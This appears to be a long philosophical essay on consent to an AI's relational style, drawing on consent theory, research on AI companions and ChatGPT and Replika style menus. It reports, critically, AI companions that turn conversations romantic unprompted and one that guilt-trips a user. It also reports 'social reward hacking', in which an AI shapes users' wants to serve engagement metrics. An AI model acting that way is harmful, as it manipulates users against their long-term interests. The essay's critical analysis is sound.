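# Consent to an AI's relational style when the AI shapes the preferences behind the choice

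## Choosing how an AI relates to you, and what consent would add

An AI's relational style is how it relates to its user, including its warmth, closeness and agreeableness, the emotion it displays, and the role it takes, such as tool, coach, friend or partner. People who use general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT, or companion apps like Replika, can now choose much of this style. But a month of conversation with a warm AI can change how much warmth a person wants, and she then judges the AI by preferences it helped form. If she says "yes, keep it this way", it is unclear what she has permitted the company behind the AI to do. Ethics and law usually handle such questions through consent, but it is hard to say what consent amounts to when one side helped form the other's preferences.

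Style matters partly because people judge an AI's conduct by its role. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, describe a hypothetical user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed. The chatbot declines to discuss his personal life and suggests he look elsewhere. That reply is a sensible limit if the chatbot is a maths tutor, but it looks like a fault if the chatbot is a mental-health screener. So a user who changes an AI's role from "tool" to "friend" also changes what counts as treating her properly, and may well raise the standard. Earp and colleagues call these relationships "layered" because the provider (the company that supplies the AI) mediates and shapes the exchange. The provider decides what the system stores and what its training rewards, so any consent a user gives has to be addressed to the provider.

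### Three routes to a style

The quickest way to choose how an AI relates to you is to change a setting. According to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), major providers have begun to let users pick between warm, friendly tones and professional, robotic ones. Companion apps offer ready-made characters. For *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), Pang, Wang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic or intimate relationships with AIs. One man chose a character whose unspoken thoughts appear in the text, and he liked that he didn't have to guess what she wanted, which he'd had to do with his ex-girlfriend.

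Other users write the persona themselves, including its name, character description, voice, and how it should address them. This gives them more control over the words than over their effect. One woman in the same interviews based her persona on a man she had fallen for, and wrote into the instructions that he did not like her. When she asked the AI whether she could be its girlfriend, it said no, and she felt rejected again. Technical knowledge does not reliably prevent users from reacting this way to behavior they set up themselves. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, spoke to ten women who had built or modified their own companions, some with timers that wake the model while the user is away. These women understood the timers but still experienced what the model did on waking as its own choice.

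The third route is drift, in which the style emerges through conversation without anyone selecting it. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions on general-purpose chatbots, and none reported setting out to find a romance. Three had started with tasks such as job applications and work advice, and four with writing or role-play. Several said the AI turned the conversation romantic by suddenly calling them "wife" or "husband", or calling itself their boyfriend.

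Counts from a larger sample are consistent with this. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. About one post in six described how the relationship began. Of all posts, 10.2% described an unintended start and 6.5% a deliberate one, and 6.6% traced the relationship to productivity use. These figures need some caution because the labels matched a second model's only moderately, and because community members have a reason to say they weren't looking for a relationship, since it makes them sound less lonely. Survey evidence from outside that community shows at least that the categories overlap. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 46.8% of chatbot users whose main purpose was something other than companionship still described the relationship in companionship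 terms.

The routes also overlap. Some of the people Lee and colleagues studied wrote their custom instructions only after a personality had emerged in conversation, and in one case the companion wrote them. That user's instructions record a style she had already drifted into, partly in the AI's own words, although they look like a persona she specified in advance. Drift makes consent hard to find in these relationships, because there may be no moment when the user faced a choice and made it.

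### Preference, choice, acceptance and consent

Even where there is such a moment, the user's answer may be a preference, a choice or an acceptance of terms rather than consent. A preference ranks one style above another, and a choice selects one of the styles on offer. Accepting terms means agreeing to the provider's contract, usually by ticking a box. A person who consents makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong them.

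Preferring a style, choosing one, accepting terms and consenting can each occur without the others. A man who wishes his office's shared assistant were blunter, but never touches the settings, has only a preference. His colleague, who taps the first tone on the list to get past the screen, has chosen a style without preferring it. Someone who ticks the box for an app that comes in only one style has accepted its terms, but she hasn't chosen a style, may have no view about styles, and probably hasn't thought about what she is allowing. A volunteer who tells a researcher "you may read my chats" has consented without choosing from a menu or agreeing to a contract, and she may even wish that he wouldn't read them.

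Consent is distinctive because it changes what others owe. Philosophers call it a normative power, meaning a capacity to alter people's rights and duties by an exercise of will. In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo (2022) gives the case of a traveller, late for a flight, who asks to borrow a car. Taking the car without permission would wrong its owner, but once the owner agrees, it no longer does. Borrowing the car may still be the wrong thing to do, for example if the owner's family badly needs it that week, and consent releases the traveller only from duties that the owner can waive in this way. Renzo explains the power by what it does for both sides. It lets people carry out plans that involve others, such as having surgery or getting their plants watered, without being wronged, and it lets the others help without wronging them.

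Philosophers disagree about what it takes to exercise this power. On the mental-state view, a person consents when she intends to waive her claim. On the behavioural view, she must also communicate that intention, or at least try to. A tap on "Friendly" usually meets neither standard, because the user is thinking only about tone and communicates only a wish about tone. For the tap to count as consent to anything more, the provider would have to make sure she understands that she is agreeing to it. Even a deliberate waiver would still have to meet the usual conditions of being informed, competent and free.

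### What a choice of style could authorise

One of the open questions Dougherty (2021) lists in *Consent* is what determines which actions a consenting person permits. For relational style, four answers are plausible, and they differ a good deal in how much consent could add.

Emotional influence is the broadest kind, and much of it needs no permission. A cheerful shop assistant, for example, influences customers without wronging them. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) calls the worrying kind "social reward hacking": an AI uses social cues to shape what users want and perceive, serving its short-term objective (longer conversations, more disclosure, better ratings) at the expense of their long-term well-being. A person can permit some pressure on her feelings, as she does when she hires a coach to nag her, but she hires the coach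 for her own purposes. It is hard to read choosing "Friendly" as permission for pressure that serves someone else's metrics.

Simulated affection raises a question of deception. If a user believes that the AI loves her, she does not know what she is agreeing to, so her agreement cannot excuse the deception. If she knows that the affection is simulated, as many users do, the case looks more like theatre. One participant interviewed by Pang and colleagues said of an AI companion that he was "just a server sitting somewhere" but that the butterflies were real anyway. An affectionate companion can also make a user feel guilty, however. Another participant felt guilty because his companion went quiet whenever he mentioned going out with female friends, and said it hoped he would not forget about it. Someone who chooses an affectionate partner has clearly asked for affection, but it is much less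 clear that they have agreed to be made to feel guilty.

The case for consent is strongest for intimate disclosures, because people already have recognised claims over private information. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) describes companions that "proactively ask users personal questions", and a warm manner makes those questions easier to answer. Letting a companion hear something does not give permission to use it in other ways, just as a woman who tells a friend a secret has not allowed the friend to sell it. Feng and colleagues compared the code of four open-source companions with that of four assistants built on the same mechanisms. The companions more often stored the model's own inferences about the user and the relationship, and more often added the user's refusals to those relationship records. The researchers did not run the systems, so the comparison covers only what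 the code provides for. It also leaves out commercial products, whose code is closed. Still, it illustrates how much a relational style can involve that users cannot see in conversation.

The last candidate is change in the user's later wants. According to *The Intercepted Self* (2025), companion AI might create desires that a person would not otherwise have developed, and might interfere with how she forms desires by predicting or eliciting them in advance. This is much less clearly a wrong than leaking a secret, since teachers, friends and novels routinely change people's wants without permission. If the user has a claim here, it is presumably against having her wants changed for another party's purposes, or by means that bypass her judgement. Consent to such a change would be peculiar, because she would give it with her old wants but would live with the result, and judge whether it was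 a good idea, with her new ones.

On a deflationary view, choosing a friendly AI doesn't call for an analysis of consent, because it is just choosing a product feature, like the voice on a satnav. Consent releases someone from a duty, and providers have no duty to keep their software from being chirpy, so the user has nothing to waive. If she dislikes the tone, she can switch it off, and if the label misled her, that is a matter for consumer protection.

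The deflationary view, that picking "Friendly" is only picking a feature, is partly right, because large effects alone do not create a need for consent. Buying a television can change how a person spends their evenings for decades, and the shop needs no waiver. The usual reply is that choices about an AI's relational style have large effects. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* calls these choices "seemingly surface-level" but "consequential", on evidence that they can turn an AI from tool to friend in users' eyes, induce demand for AI companionship and alter beliefs about AI consciousness. This evidence does undermine the idea that tone can be considered separately from the attachment and later demand that come with it. But if picking "Friendly" is only picking a feature, it also authorises nothing, so a provider that wants to mine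 disclosures or cultivate attachment cannot treat that choice as the user's permission.

### Ana's two answers

Suppose Ana installs a chatbot and picks the friendly style on day 1. She talks to it daily. On day 30 the provider asks if she wants to keep the style, and she says yes.

Normally Ana's second yes would carry more weight, because on day 1 she was guessing from a label and by day 30 she knows what the style is like on a bad evening. But the AI supplied all of that experience. This would be harmless if the experience had only informed her, but it may also have changed what she wants. Suppose that on day 1 she wanted quick answers with a little cheer, and on day 30 she wants someone to tell about her day. She may have discovered a wish that she had all along, or the month may have given it to her. If the month gave it to her, her preference is endogenous, meaning that the process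 she is now judging helped to produce it. She would say yes in either case, and she may not be able to tell which happened, since she can't compare herself with an Ana who spent the month with the plain style.

Kirk and colleagues describe the difficulty in general terms. The relationship shapes a user's preferences, which set the standard the AI is supposed to meet, and also her perceptions, which she uses to judge whether the AI has met it. Early evidence suggests that a month is long enough to change how users see an AI. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 users of AI companions a new, generic chatbot, and by the third week they saw it much as they saw their own companions. These people already had companions, so a newcomer like Ana might take longer. Whether the user chose the AI also seems to matter little. *AI emotional support is better only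 when chosen* (2026) reports that exposure to AI emotional support shifted people's later preferences even when they had not chosen it.

Mahari and Pataranutaporn, two researchers at the MIT Media Lab, raised the problem early in *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’* (2024). They asked, "can we meaningfully consent to engaging in an AI relationship", especially when for many people the alternative is nothing at all. They doubted it because of a power imbalance, since these systems draw on the charm of all human culture while submitting to the user's every wish. The point about alternatives is weaker than it looks. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a patient who agrees to risky experimental surgery because the untreated illness would leave him incapacitated. The surgeon still seems to do nothing wrong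 by operating. Ana, in any case, does have an alternative, because she can switch to the plain style with one tap.

Mahari and Pataranutaporn also reported in their essay that people who see, or want to see, caring motives in an AI use language that elicits caring replies, which creates "an echo chamber of affection". Yet one policy they suggested would let a companion grow more engaging, charming or flirtatious over time if the user desires it and shows no signs of social isolation or addiction. Ana shows no such signs. She sees her friends and sleeps well, but she wants more from the AI than she did a month ago. Under the policy, that desire would justify giving her more, whatever caused it.

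## What informed consent requires of such a choice

Medical and research ethics usually list five elements of informed consent: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and consent itself. The bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, accept this as a list of what institutions check for, but not as a definition. They define informed consent as an autonomous authorisation, which a person gives when she substantially understands a proposal, is substantially free from control by others, and intentionally authorises someone to carry it out.

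Someone who authorises an act gives permission for it knowingly and takes on some responsibility for the result. A patient who simply submits to a doctor's orders has not done this. Faden and Beauchamp compare such a patient to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal and in no way gives permission for it.

Institutions use the same phrase in a second sense, for consent that satisfies their rules, and a person can consent in one sense but not the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old who decides, after years of thought, to give a kidney to her twin, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She authorises the operation autonomously, but her consent has no legal effect. They also cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counts as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not.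 When Ana ticked the box for the chatbot's terms, she gave something like the North Carolina kind of consent, which may satisfy the provider's lawyers but doesn't show that she authorised anything.

Faden and Beauchamp reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, though they grant that one could extend the concept to any substantially autonomous authorisation. Whether it is worth extending depends on what the provider does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* applies the requirement to interventions in a person's body or private sphere, at least when they are substantial. Cultivating Ana's attachment over a month of private conversations about her day is plausibly a substantial intervention, though setting a cheerful tone is not. The medical conditions for consent are a reasonable test of whether she permitted this cultivation by tapping "Friendly".

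### Competence and authorisation

Ana is competent to choose a style. In *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their textbook on biomedical ethics, Beauchamp and Childress define competence as the ability to perform a task, so a person may be competent to make one decision but not another. To decide about treatment, a patient must be able to understand the relevant information, judge it by her own values, intend an outcome and communicate her wishes. Ana can do all of this, but the provider has never met her and doesn't know that she can.

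Some bioethicists hold that riskier decisions require greater competence. Beauchamp and Childress reply that risk does not change how much ability a decision requires, but it does change how much evidence of that ability others should want before they act on the decision. On that view, a provider can assume a user is competent when she picks a tone, but it needs better evidence before it lets an intimate style deepen for months with someone who might be fourteen or in a manic episode.

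A generally competent person can also lack competence for a single decision. Beauchamp and Childress describe a patient with back pain who wanted to keep wearing a brace. An eminent surgeon pressed her to have an operation, and she could not bring herself to refuse him, although she made other decisions well. Ana has no reason to defer to the AI on day 1, but by day 30 she may not want to disappoint it. Her later answer would then be better informed but would meet the competence condition less well than her first.

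Ana clearly fails the authorisation condition, because she meant only to set a tone. The provider might answer that the terms she accepted cover the rest. Some hospitals have similarly let medical students practise pelvic examinations on anaesthetised women, arguing that each woman gave general consent when she entered a teaching hospital. Beauchamp and Childress object that such consent does not specify which procedures students might take part in, and they think hospitals should ask for specific consent or use volunteers. A clause about "personalising your experience" is no more specific about cultivating attachment.

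Perhaps Ana trusts the provider. Beauchamp and Childress allow that a patient who signs a form unread may be autonomously putting herself in her doctor's hands, although she doesn't thereby authorise the particular procedure. Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, treat this kind of trust as a good shortcut when an institution does what people trust it to do, and as a way to manipulate them when it doesn't. Ana's trust would be warranted if the provider shaped the AI's style for her benefit. If the provider earns more the longer she talks to the AI, she needs a further reason to believe that its style was shaped for her benefit.

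### What a notice would have to say

Informed consent does not always require disclosure. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a physician can consent to undergo a procedure she already knows well without anyone explaining it. An engineer who trains companion models might be in the same position, but Ana is not, so the provider has to tell her what matters. According to Beauchamp and Faden's *Informed Consent* (1995), that means the material risks, those a reasonable patient needs to understand to decide among the alternatives. A good chance that the friendly style will change what Ana wants from an AI is relevant to whether she should choose it over the plain one.

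Such a warning is hard to word because a change in what someone wants can also change how she judges that change. A patient considers nausea bad both before and after taking a drug, but Ana may see a growing desire for intimate conversation as a loss on day 1 and a discovery on day 30. A warning that "you may come to want more of this" could even pass for an advertisement. The notice therefore has to describe the change in terms Ana would recognise on both days, such as how long people talk, how personal the talk becomes, and how hard they find it to switch back. It should also include how often the change occurs and any interest the provider has in it.

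Suppose a provider had measured these effects. With invented figures, its notice might read:

> After a month of the friendly style, 3 in 10 people want longer and more personal conversations than they did at the start, compared with 1 in 10 on the plain style. Some find it hard to switch back from the friendly style. We earn more when you talk more. If we ask you later whether to keep this style, using it may have partly shaped your answer.

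This would tell Ana about an effect she probably hadn't considered, while she can still judge it by what she originally wanted. She could write down what she wants from the AI now, or ask a friend to tell her if she changes. The second sentence also gives her a reason to discount the provider's later question, so a provider that hopes to rely on her later answer has a motive to leave that sentence out.

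Ana can't tell from the notice whether she will be one of the three. Showing her the notice doesn't secure her permission either, since she could read every word and still tap "Friendly" thinking only of the tone. Doctors have often overlooked the difference between informing patients and asking their permission. In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden describe, only 26% of American physicians mentioned a patient's permission, consent or agreement when asked what informed consent meant, and the majority seem to have thought of it as giving information. To get Ana's permission, the provider would need to ask her separately about the change itself and let her refuse it, for example by offering a friendly style that does not become more intimate over time.

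### Treatments that change what a patient wants

People can consent to an intervention even if it will alter their preferences. Some go to psychotherapists to reduce their desire for alcohol or to become more interested in company. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver a current to part of the brain, most often to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. The current can also affect mood and drive, and it leaves some patients impulsive or apathetic. Patients consent to both treatments, and few people think their consent is worthless.

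A psychotherapy client usually names the change she wants, so her new preference results from a plan she made while she held the old one. With brain stimulation, the change in motivation is often unwanted, but the clinical team can warn the patient, watch for it, and turn down the current to see what she says with less stimulation. In both cases, a professional has a duty to look after the patient. Ana named no change, and nobody is watching for one. But she has no implant and can stop using the AI whenever she likes, so if the effect on her is small, a much less demanding form of consent would be enough.

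Turning down the current and asking again is a good way to find out whether a treatment is causing a patient's answer. Beauchamp and Childress recommend a version of this for a harder case. A man of twenty-eight decided to stop kidney dialysis, and his wife and physician agreed not to restart it even if he asked for it under the influence of pain or other bodily changes. He woke in pain and asked for dialysis. They refused, and he died four hours later. Beauchamp and Childress think his wife and physician should have restarted dialysis to clear the urea that might have been affecting his mind, and then asked him what he wanted. Dialysis would have removed the suspected influence and left him otherwise much as he was. A weekend on the plain style would stop the warm replies but probably not undo a month of attachment, so Ana's answer on Monday would be weaker evidence than his would have been.

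### Understanding something before experiencing it

The philosopher L. A. Paul has an argument that threatens the understanding condition even if the provider discloses everything it knows. In standard decision theory a person chooses the act with the highest expected value. She multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, and adds up the results:

EV(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × V(outcome)

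Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that for some choices a person cannot determine V. Her example is Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment, who knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she cannot say how much she would value seeing it. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be the person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Paul argues that having a first child is usually both, so it is not rational to decide whether to have one by imagining what it would be like.

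Paul considers and rejects several solutions. Rules for deciding under ignorance, such as picking the act whose worst outcome is least bad, work without probabilities but still require the chooser to assign values to the outcomes. Other people's testimony doesn't supply those values, since someone who has tasted neither Vegemite nor Marmite learns little from hearing that they taste similar. Labeling one possible outcome "delicious" doesn't help either, because she still doesn't know how intense the pleasure would be.

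Ana can learn what the friendly style's tone is like by trying it for five minutes, as she could with the taste of Vegemite. Using it for the month is more like having a child. According to one contribution to *Transformative experiences* (2015), an online discussion with Paul and Paul Bloom, the transformative part of parenthood is forming the attachment, which carries "a distinctive kind of preference change" and depends partly on the particular child. Attachment to a chatbot is presumably much weaker, but it also takes time to form. A free trial short enough to leave Ana's preferences unchanged is therefore too short to show her what it would be like to have changed.

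One reply to Paul is that a person can estimate V from statistics about other people. If 80 out of 100 people similar to Ana are glad after a month that they chose the friendly style, she has some reason to expect that she would be too, even if she cannot imagine it. Paul answers in her book on transformative experience that data about large groups do not tell you how you in particular will respond. The same is true of most operations, yet patients still use survival rates to decide about them. Informed consent requires substantial understanding, which is much less than knowing what the outcome will feel like. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang criticizes Paul more generally, arguing that choices in which a later event transforms the chooser pose no difficulty for standard accounts of rational choice.

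The reply from statistics is right about choices in general, but in Ana's case it depends on which statistics she gets. The 80 satisfied users are judging the month by wants that the month may have given them, so their approval has the same defect as Ana's second yes. Figures on how users' wants changed avoid this defect because they don't rely on anyone's approval. In the notice's invented numbers, 3 in every 10 users of the friendly style changed. If the two groups were alike at the start, the style produced a net 2 of those 3 changes, which adds 20 percentage points to a typical newcomer's chance of changing in this way. On day 1, Ana can judge by her present values whether she minds that.

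Paul's argument leaves room for this. It applies only to choices that people base on what an outcome will be like, and she grants that one might rationally order a strange dish as a fun, low-stakes gamble. The right figures would help Ana judge whether the friendly style is such a gamble. She had no figures when she chose, so although she understood the tone she was getting, she didn't know how likely it was to change her.

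### Coercion, manipulation and ordinary influence

Nobody forced Ana to tap "Friendly", but a choice can be involuntary for other reasons. Mandava and Millum, writing about recruitment for medical research, sort kinds of influence by whether they respect a person's autonomy, and then ask separately whether the person's consent is still valid. The first three columns of the table below follow their account, and the last applies it to AI styles.

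| Influence | Their example | Is the consent valid? | Possible form with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A runner points out to a friend that his marathon is a month away | Yes | An honest comparison of the styles |
| Offer | A man offers $20 to have his car washed | Yes | A free month of a premium style |
| Deceptive manipulation | A seller describes a broken bike as perfect | No | Describing a style as "just a tone" while knowing that it changes users' wants |
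| Motivational manipulation | A Hare Krishna member hands a passer-by a flower, then asks for a donation | It can be | A companion that sounds hurt when the user says goodnight |
| Circumstantial manipulation | A diner "forgets" his wallet, so his friend pays | It can be | A false alert that brings the user back to a sales offer |
| Coercion | A robber demands money at gunpoint | No, if there is no reasonable alternative | A threat to erase a companion's memory unless the user accepts new terms |

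On day 1 Ana faced nothing worse than an appealing label, and she could have chosen the plain style with one tap. Whether the provider also deceived her depends on what it knew. If it had evidence that the friendly style changes people's wants and told her that the style affected only the tone, it misled her as the bike seller misled the buyer, and she did not consent to the change. Saying nothing despite that evidence would also fail the disclosure condition, because Mandava and Millum require researchers to disclose what they have good reason to think could determine a participant's decision. If the provider had no such evidence, it did not deceive her, but she was still poorly informed.

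In the case of motivational manipulation, the passer-by gives money because the flower makes her feel that she owes something, although her considered preference is to keep the money. More surprisingly, Mandava and Millum hold that the Hare Krishna member wrongs her but that her consent is valid, because she knows what she is paying for and could walk away. By the same reasoning, if a companion sounds hurt and Ana agrees to talk for another hour because she feels guilty about leaving, her consent is valid, but the provider still wrongs her.

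This account fits short encounters better than long ones. It identifies manipulation by comparing the desire a person acts on with what she would endorse on reflection. What the passer-by would endorse has not changed when she opens her wallet, but a month of conversation might change what Ana would endorse. The comparison would then show no conflict, no matter how the provider had caused the change.

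### Having the capacity and using it

Ana could have thought carefully about the styles, but she glanced at the label and tapped. Faden and Beauchamp would say this matters, because for them the act of consenting must itself be autonomous, and being able to act autonomously isn't enough.

Most people seem to be less demanding. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, gave 364 people stories about someone who says yes to surgery, to sex or to a police search. In one version the character thinks it through, in another he is able to but doesn't bother, and in a third he is unable to. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that he had consented. Only being unable to think it through lowered the ratings, which averaged 5.98 for the careful character, 6.38 for the careless one and 4.78 for the incapable one.

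A second study, with 384 people, used worse examples of careless choices. The character agreed to surgery on impulse, under peer pressure, out of superstition or without informing himself, and the story stated that surgery was the wrong choice for him. Carelessness still made no significant difference overall (5.93, against 6.15 for the careful character). The result was less clear in the case closest to Ana's, where the character had failed to inform himself. His rating did not differ reliably from either the careful character's or the incapable one's in follow-up tests.

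In the third study, a man named Sam asks Jessica, who is in hospital, whether he can sell her diamond bracelet. He suspects that she will regret the sale, but he sells the bracelet to a stranger anyway. Carelessness did affect judgments in this study. Ratings of Jessica's consent fell from 5.84 when she thought it over to 4.80 when she did not, and to 2.75 when medication left her unable to. The share of participants who said that the buyer now owned the bracelet fell from 81% to 57% and then to 21%. Part of the effect of carelessness may have come from participants seeing the careless Jessica as less capable, which the story was not meant to suggest. The sample was also small, at 153 people, because about half of the recruits failed the checks.

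By this popular standard, Ana's quick tap is probably valid consent to a friendly tone. The studies give much less support for treating it as consent to a change in what she wants, because the characters in them all knew what they were being asked to allow. Popular judgement is also lenient. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers cite earlier work by Sommers in which people tended to count an interaction as consensual even when one party had lied about something as important as having HIV. Most philosophers and lawyers reject that view.

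However, the participants judged Sam's sale of the bracelet much less permissible when Jessica hadn't thought it over (2.43, against 4.14 when she had), even though on average they still thought she had consented. Similarly, a provider could be right that Ana agreed and still act badly by taking advantage of how little thought she gave it.

### What the provider does with a yes

The conditions so far mostly concern Ana's state of mind and what others did to influence it. Renzo argues that consent also depends on how the person who receives it responds. He imagines seeing on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. He doesn't want his son to become a thief, so he silently waives his claim to the money. Renzo thinks this is real consent and that the son does not steal. But the consent is defective, because the son would have taken the money without it. People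 want consent to guide how others treat them, but here the father adjusts his consent to what his son was already going to do.

In what Renzo calls full-blooded consent, the consenter intends to waive her claim, and the recipient looks for signs of that decision and acts on them. Predicting the decision is not enough. In an example Renzo borrows, a hurricane threatens a man's porch while he is abroad, and his neighbour Katya infers that he would want her to come onto his property and reinforce it. She may well be justified in doing so, but she isn't responding to his decision, because she would draw the same inference if he had privately decided against it. Similarly, a provider that infers from usage data that people like Ana wouldn't mind growing attached isn't responding to Ana's decision, and it has no emergency that might justify acting on the inference.

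Defective consent still removes the duty, but it leaves what Renzo calls a moral remainder. The recipient may owe an apology, compensation or at least an explanation, although the consenter has no right to demand it. This gives users little protection, because a company can easily neglect a duty when no one has the right to insist on it.

How Renzo's distinction applies to Ana depends on what she had in mind on day 1. If she was thinking only about tone, she did not give even defective consent to having her wants changed. Suppose instead that she thought, "if it changes me, fine". If the provider never asked her about such a change and would have gone ahead anyway, her consent was defective, and the provider owes her at least an explanation. Her consent would be full-blooded only if the provider had asked her and would have held back if she had said no.

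Renzo does not discuss recipients who know more than the person consenting, but that difference in knowledge matters here. Katya has to guess what her neighbour wants, whereas a provider that has measured the effects of its friendly style, and knows that its sign-up screen never mentions them, has good reason to believe that most people who tap "Friendly" are not agreeing to those effects. It therefore cannot claim to have taken the tap as permission in good faith. The more it learns about how the style changes people, the less it can rely on choices they made without knowing this.

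Renzo thinks the power to consent serves people poorly when their permission merely tracks what the other party has already decided to do. If the friendly month produced Ana's second yes, on day 30, her permission tracks the provider's conduct in this way. The father on the security camera at least knew that he was adjusting his will and had a reason for it, whereas Ana may not know that hers has changed.

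## How defaults, labels and onboarding steer the first choice

Before Ana made her first choice on day 1, the provider had already decided which styles she could pick, what to call them, and which one she would get if she did nothing. Her first choice is therefore not necessarily a safer basis for consent than her second, even though the AI had not yet had time to change what she wanted.

### The menus in ChatGPT and Replika

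ChatGPT's Personalization settings have two sets of style controls. The first, "Base style and tone", offers Default and six named personalities: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI describes each one and suggests what it is best for. It describes Default as "clear and neutral" and Friendly as "warm and chatty", and suggests Friendly for people who want a sounding board or help with personal reflection.

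The second set consists of dials, which OpenAI announced in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users can ask for More or Less warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis, or leave each on Default. In OpenAI's sample replies to a request for interview tips, the warmer version opens with "You've got this", and the less warm one with "Preparation should include company research".

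OpenAI tells users that a personality doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows, and that saved memories may override the personality. That explanation doesn't cover whether a personality affects how long people talk, how attached they become, or what they later want from an AI.

According to the sign-up instructions for Replika, a companion app, a new user enters her first name, email address and pronouns. She then chooses a gender and a 3D avatar for her companion, adjusts its hair, skin and eyes, and names it. When she finishes, she claims her "first daily login reward". When Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues audited five of the most popular companion apps in November 2025, Replika also gave them a lengthy survey about the user's desires and mental health, which the instructions don't mention (*Playing Games with My Heart*, 2026).

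Users set the companion's role in a separate menu on its profile. Replika's *How do I change my relationship status* lists friend, romantic partner, sister or brother, and mentor, and every role except friend requires a paid subscription. So a newcomer chooses her companion's eye colour, but its role stays "friend" unless she pays.

| Screen | What it asks | Starting option | What it leaves out |
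|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, base style and tone | Which personality to use | Default | Effects on the user |
| ChatGPT, characteristics | More or less warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis | Default | How warm the default already is |
| Replika, sign-up | The user's details and the character's looks and name | None described | What role the character will play |
| Replika, relationship status | Friend, romantic partner, sibling or mentor | Friend, the only free option | Any role that isn't a relationship, such as a tool |

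### Why people keep the default

Psychologists usually give three explanations for why people stay with a preselected option. Changing it takes effort, and ChatGPT users first have to know that the menu exists. People may also read the default as a recommendation from someone who knows the product better than they do. Finally, the default serves as a reference point, so moving away from it feels like giving something up. "Less warmth" sounds like a loss, but the same replies might appeal to someone who saw them labelled "plain".

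Defaults have a large effect on choices, on average. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults shifted choices by about two thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.68). By a common conversion, if 50% of people would take an option when they have to opt in, about 77% would keep it when they have to opt out. The results varied a lot, and in two of the studies people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

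These studies covered areas such as consumer products, health and the environment, so the figure is only a rough guide to AI styles. A ChatGPT user sees the style every day and can change it at any time, which should weaken the effect. But someone who has only ever used one style may not realise that it is a style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the "Nerdy" preset accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses before OpenAI retired it in March 2026. That fits a strong default effect, but also the simpler explanation that few people wanted that style.

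OpenAI can also change ChatGPT's default style while keeping the name Default. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) introduced a model that was "warmer by default", while the menu described Default as a "balanced style and tone". A user who had never touched the settings got a warmer AI once she moved to the new model. The dials offer only More and Less, so she can't see from them where the midpoint is or that it has moved.

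The word "neutral", which OpenAI uses for its Default style, doesn't help users much either. In one of OpenAI's sample questions, someone whose message has gone unanswered for an hour wonders if they are overthinking it. The Default reply begins "It's totally normal to start spiraling a bit", while the Efficient reply begins "You are assuming intent from silence." Many people would prefer the Default reply, but it offers comfort, so a user who didn't want that from an AI would not avoid it by choosing the neutral option.

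Training for one preset can also affect the others. OpenAI traced a rise in ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The goblin mentions were harmless, but a habit of flattery or intimacy that a company trains into one optional style might spread the same way to users who never chose that style.

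### The options and their names

A provider also steers users through the options it offers. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Simo (2025), an OpenAI executive, writes that ChatGPT's list is short because OpenAI's research shows that many people prefer "simple, guided control" to a large number of settings. Simo adds that people who want finer control can write custom instructions. This is a reasonable way to design a menu.

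Which features get a control at all matters more. ChatGPT has a dial for emojis but none for how readily it agrees with the user. The closest option is Candid, which promises "honest feedback", but a user who wants both warmth and honest disagreement has to work out a combination of settings or write her own instructions. Simo recognises the problem with giving people all the agreement they might ask for. She writes that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might think about making him always agree with her, but it is "pretty clear why that wouldn't be a good idea".

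In the companion apps, Rauh and colleagues counted 19 cases where a missing choice was likely to harm the user, 11 of them in Replika. Those cases concern the apps' whole interface, so they don't show that Replika lacks 11 relational styles. But every role in Replika's menu is a relationship, so a user who opens it has no option to decline one and is never asked whether she wants one.

Labels can make the same style more or less attractive. When OpenAI updated its presets in November 2025, it renamed "Listener" as "Friendly" and "Robot" as "Efficient". Users could guess from "Robot" that the style might feel cold, but "Efficient" describes only its benefit. Most of the current labels are complimentary. OpenAI also says that turning up the warmth makes the AI sound "more sincere and kind", and users could easily mistake sounding more sincere for being more honest.

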